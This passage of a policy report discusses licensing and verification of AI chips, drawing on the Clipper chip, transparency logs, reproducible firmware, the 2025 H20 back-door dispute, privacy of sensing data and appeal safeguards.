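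Neither agency could do this alone, but once the police had combined the parts, they had the chip's whole key, which could also open other calls from the same phone. Signatures from several parties avoid this problem because each party signs separately and never hands over its key. As MIT OpenCourseWare material notes, the government never adequately explained what would stop overzealous or corrupt officials from misusing the escrow system.

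The cipher was secret. To reassure people, the government invited a panel of outside experts to review it, and they found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. But when the government asked for public comments, only two of the 320 replies were positive. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against the chip, and in a March 1994 poll 80% of Americans opposed it. Apple, IBM and AT&T were among the companies that objected, even though AT&T had agreed to put the chip in its secure telephone.

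Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw outside the cipher that the panel had reviewed. He wanted to know what stopped someone from using the encryption without sending the field that the police needed. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the National Security Agency gave him sample devices and agreed to let him publish his results. The receiving chip could check the field only by its 16-bit checksum. There are 65,536 possible checksums, so a user could try fake fields until one passed. The call would then go through as normal, but the police would get nothing useful from the field.

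Kehl and colleagues call this the final blow to Clipper. Blaze himself thinks Clipper would have failed anyway, because it needed expensive hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free, and a database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four reasons researchers have given for the end of the wider policy: public knowledge of cryptography, legal challenges, conflict with Congress, and industry's fear of losing sales abroad. It adds that researchers have done little to establish how much each one mattered.

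An operating licence for AI chips can stop a computation without exposing anyone's data, so it threatens privacy less than Clipper did. But buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives than telephone users had, so they would find it harder to reject a system they distrust. A regulator could therefore impose a bad design for longer before buyers rejected it, which makes outside review more important.

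### How outsiders could check the signers

#### Public logs

A *transparency log* is a public list that people can add to but cannot secretly delete from. Web browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that identify websites. A firmware log would contain the hash of every version the maker or regulator had signed, and chips would reject any version not in the log.

The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. Changing or deleting any old entry would change that final hash. To prove that a file is one of eight entries, the maker needs to supply only three other hashes, or 20 for a million entries. The maker can send this proof with the firmware file, so a chip without an internet connection could check it.

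The log's operator might show one list to the public and another to a particular customer. To prevent this, several independent organisations could compare their copies and sign the final hash, and the chip would check their signatures. The chip would need new start-up code for this, so the check would fully bind the maker only on future chips.

A log makes it much harder to approve firmware secretly, though it does not prevent bad approvals. It could also cover licences, but a public list of them would reveal how many chips each company was running. To avoid this, the authority could publish only hashes and totals, and let each owner look up its own entries.

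Proving that the authority did *not* sign something is harder. Governments might want this proof for chips that a rival claims to have lost, since a chip without a licence cannot run. *Technical Options* says the proof would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key. If each device numbered its signatures, a log with numbers 1 to 499 and 501 would show that entry 500 was missing.

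#### Builds that others can reproduce

When reviewers build firmware from its source code and compare its hash with that of the signed file, the hashes often differ even though the source code is the same. For example, the compiler, which turns source code into the file a chip runs, may write the time into that file, so a version compiled at 14:02 will have a different hash from one compiled at 15:10. Engineers can remove such differences by using the same time stamp, file locations and compiler version for every build. Anyone with the source code can then confirm that the signed file came from it.

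Publishing a security fix immediately can be risky, because attackers can study the change and use the flaw on chips that still run the old version. The maker could log the update's hash at once, show the code to reviewers in confidence, and publish it after owners have had a month to install the fix.

#### Open designs

OpenTitan and Caliptra are small security processors that check firmware and hold keys. Their designs are open, so anyone can look for flaws. Google helped start both, and NVIDIA was among Caliptra's founders. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending one of them to build the guarantee processor for FlexHEG. They also suggest encouraging companies to publish designs they already use, such as the one for the processor that manages NVIDIA's GPUs.

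An open design does not show that the factory followed it, so someone would still have to take apart a random sample of finished chips. If 1% of a batch had been altered, destroying 300 randomly chosen chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. For H100s at 2025 prices, that would cost about $9 million, not counting laboratory work.

Taking chips apart would not reveal whether someone at the factory had copied their secret keys. Petrie notes that outsiders need to investigate how keys get into the chips, as well as how the chips are designed and made. For a treaty, *Technical Options* suggests that each country monitoring the factory publish its own table of the chips' public keys. Anyone could then compare the tables to spot a fake chip that one country had slipped in.

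#### Paid testing

Petrie recommends independent testers, but testers whom the maker chooses and pays may worry about losing the next contract. The regulator could instead charge every maker a fee to fund the testing, assign the testers itself, and let them publish their findings once a fix is available.

That arrangement leaves the regulator to review its own rules, so testers should also be able to examine how the regulator stores its keys and report to another body, such as a parliamentary committee. The Clipper chip is a good argument for giving outsiders working devices and a right to publish, because Blaze's experiments revealed a flaw that the official panel had not been asked to look for.

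### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that others could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain the alleged back doors and submit supporting documents.

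The regulator, as quoted by TRT World, said that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. These are reasons for suspicion, but neither amounts to finding a back door in the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

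NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no back doors and no way for anyone to access or control them remotely. It then published a longer post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* attributes the post to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer.

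In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He cites the Clipper chip as proof that such schemes create weaknesses and destroy trust, and contrasts them with optional software that customers control.

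His security argument is strong against a secret switch that works with a single key. It is weaker against a published licence system that needs several signatures, because stealing one key would not be enough to control the chips. NVIDIA is already a single point of control of the kind he criticises, since it alone signs its GPUs' firmware, although owners can refuse its updates.

The dispute also shows that a denial settles little when the firmware is closed, since NVIDIA had no easy way to prove its answer to China. A public log, reproducible firmware and tests by experts whom both sides accepted would have given them evidence to check.

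Since then NVIDIA has decided to make Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, compulsory for many foreign cloud companies. Customers know about the service, so it is not a back door, but the requirement will probably make foreign governments more interested in who receives its data.

### Who sees the data from sensing

A system that only collects evidence gives governments less power to abuse. *International Security Applications* argues that under such an agreement the operator would always know what it was being asked to prove, and could refuse an unlawful request. A refusal would still have a price, since other governments might treat it as a sign of cheating. The data can also be sensitive:

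| Data | Who would receive it | What it could reveal | How to limit this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location replies | Chip maker or landmark operator | Where a company is opening new sites | Report only whether the chip is in the permitted area |
| Power recordings | Verifier | When a company trains models and how busy it is | Analyse them on site and send out only alarms |
| Network hashes | Verifier | Customers' messages, if each hash covers too little text | Cover more text with each hash |
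| Chip registry | Government or treaty body | How much computing power each company owns | Restrict searches and record who makes them |
| Cloud customer records | Cloud company, then the regulator | Names, payments and login times | Hand over details only for flagged customers |

Personal information is mainly a problem in the last row. The others mostly concern trade secrets, although inspection videos may also show staff.

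Location checks can be designed to reveal less than they usually do. Petrie and colleagues describe a chip that contacts the landmark without identifying itself and times the reply. The chip then signs a statement that it is in a permitted area, without disclosing the measurement. This works only if the owner cannot tamper with the chip's clock.

Power recordings need careful handling because attackers have long used detailed power measurements to extract secret keys from chips. At 10 million readings a second and two bytes per reading, a single probe produces about 1.7 terabytes a day. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector still worked well at a much lower rate, which would cut this to less than 7 gigabytes a day and give a spy less information.

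Between rival states, the safest option is to keep confidential data on site. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that would let only information agreed in advance leave the site. Confidential data could not leave, even in encrypted form.

#### How long to keep it

Short storage periods protect operators, but old records can expose cheating that was missed at the time. *Technical Options* suggests rerunning an improved detector on old logs, so that an operator who evaded the current version could still be caught by a later one. It also describes two ways to keep logs without giving regulators a constant view of current work. The operator could hold the logs and release them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or the regulator could get access after a delay, when the secrets in them were less valuable.

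The right retention period depends on the data. A location reply that passed has little value after a few months, so the verifier could delete it then. The operator could keep the original power and network data for several years, while the verifier keeps only the hashes. Cloud customers' personal details should be kept only long enough to allow an investigation.

#### Contesting an alarm

An operator accused of secret training may be unable to disprove the accusation without revealing the work it wants to protect. *Technical Options* proposes that the operator could show the verifier a different, harmless job that sets off the same alarm. This would show that the alarm was weak evidence, though it would not prove that the original job was harmless.

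To do this, the operator needs the recording and some access to the detector. That access conflicts with keeping the detector secret from people who want to evade it. An independent expert could run the operator's examples through the detector and report only the results. The chip's user should also be able to contest a finding, since a cloud company may prefer to drop an accused customer rather than argue on its behalf.

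Sensors cannot determine some things, such as whether a model did harm. *Resourced Authority* separates these judgements from facts that hardware can attest to, such as which model ran and how much computing it used. It treats a finding of harm as a claim that people can challenge and then appeal to a slower, more trusted process.

### Public safeguards

With published criteria, owners know in advance what they have to do to get a licence, and outsiders can compare decisions. For example, outsiders could see that two companies with similar customers and security applied, and only the one that had criticised the government was refused. The authority should give written reasons for each refusal and send secret evidence to an independent reviewer with clearance to see it.

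**Appeals** have to finish before licences expire. If a company's licences have 30 days left when the authority refuses renewal and the appeal takes 90 days, its chips are off for 60 days even if it wins. For 10,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, that would waste $28.8 million. But extending every licence until the appeal ends would help smugglers, who could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations by running a thousand H100s for 60 more days. The authority could give automatic extensions to companies whose chips have recently passed an inspection and require others to let an inspector in first. Chandra and colleagues similarly want any halt to be a pause with a review instead of an instant kill switch.

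**Court review** gives owners a decision from someone outside the authority. In the United States this would probably need a new law, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export decisions from most of the ordinary rules on court review of government agencies. Companies can still bring constitutional claims. A foreign owner might doubt that an American court would overrule its own government on national security. Under a treaty, member states could set up a joint appeals panel, but its rulings would affect the chips only if the keyholders had agreed to sign whatever it ordered.

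**Reports to legislators** can show whether the authority needs its powers. The US government's annual report on legal wiretaps, which Blaze describes, is a useful model. In the 1990s, officials warned that strong encryption would help criminals escape surveillance. The report for 2010 listed 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them, and it never kept them from getting the evidence. A licensing authority could likewise report how many applications it refused, how many lawful chips it stopped by mistake, how many appeals succeeded, and how many smuggled chips its refusals disabled.

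Expiry dates force legislators to decide whether to continue the system. *International Security Applications* also suggests writing limits into national laws or constitutions, so that governments could use the controls only against serious threats to international security and never on people's personal devices.

A licensing law is harder to end than an ordinary one, because every chip that needed a licence would stop if the authority closed and nobody signed new licences. The law would have to require the authority, before closing, to sign a final update that removed the licence check. Legislators could have the keyholders prepare that update at the start and leave it with a court, so that officials who wanted to keep their powers could not withhold it.
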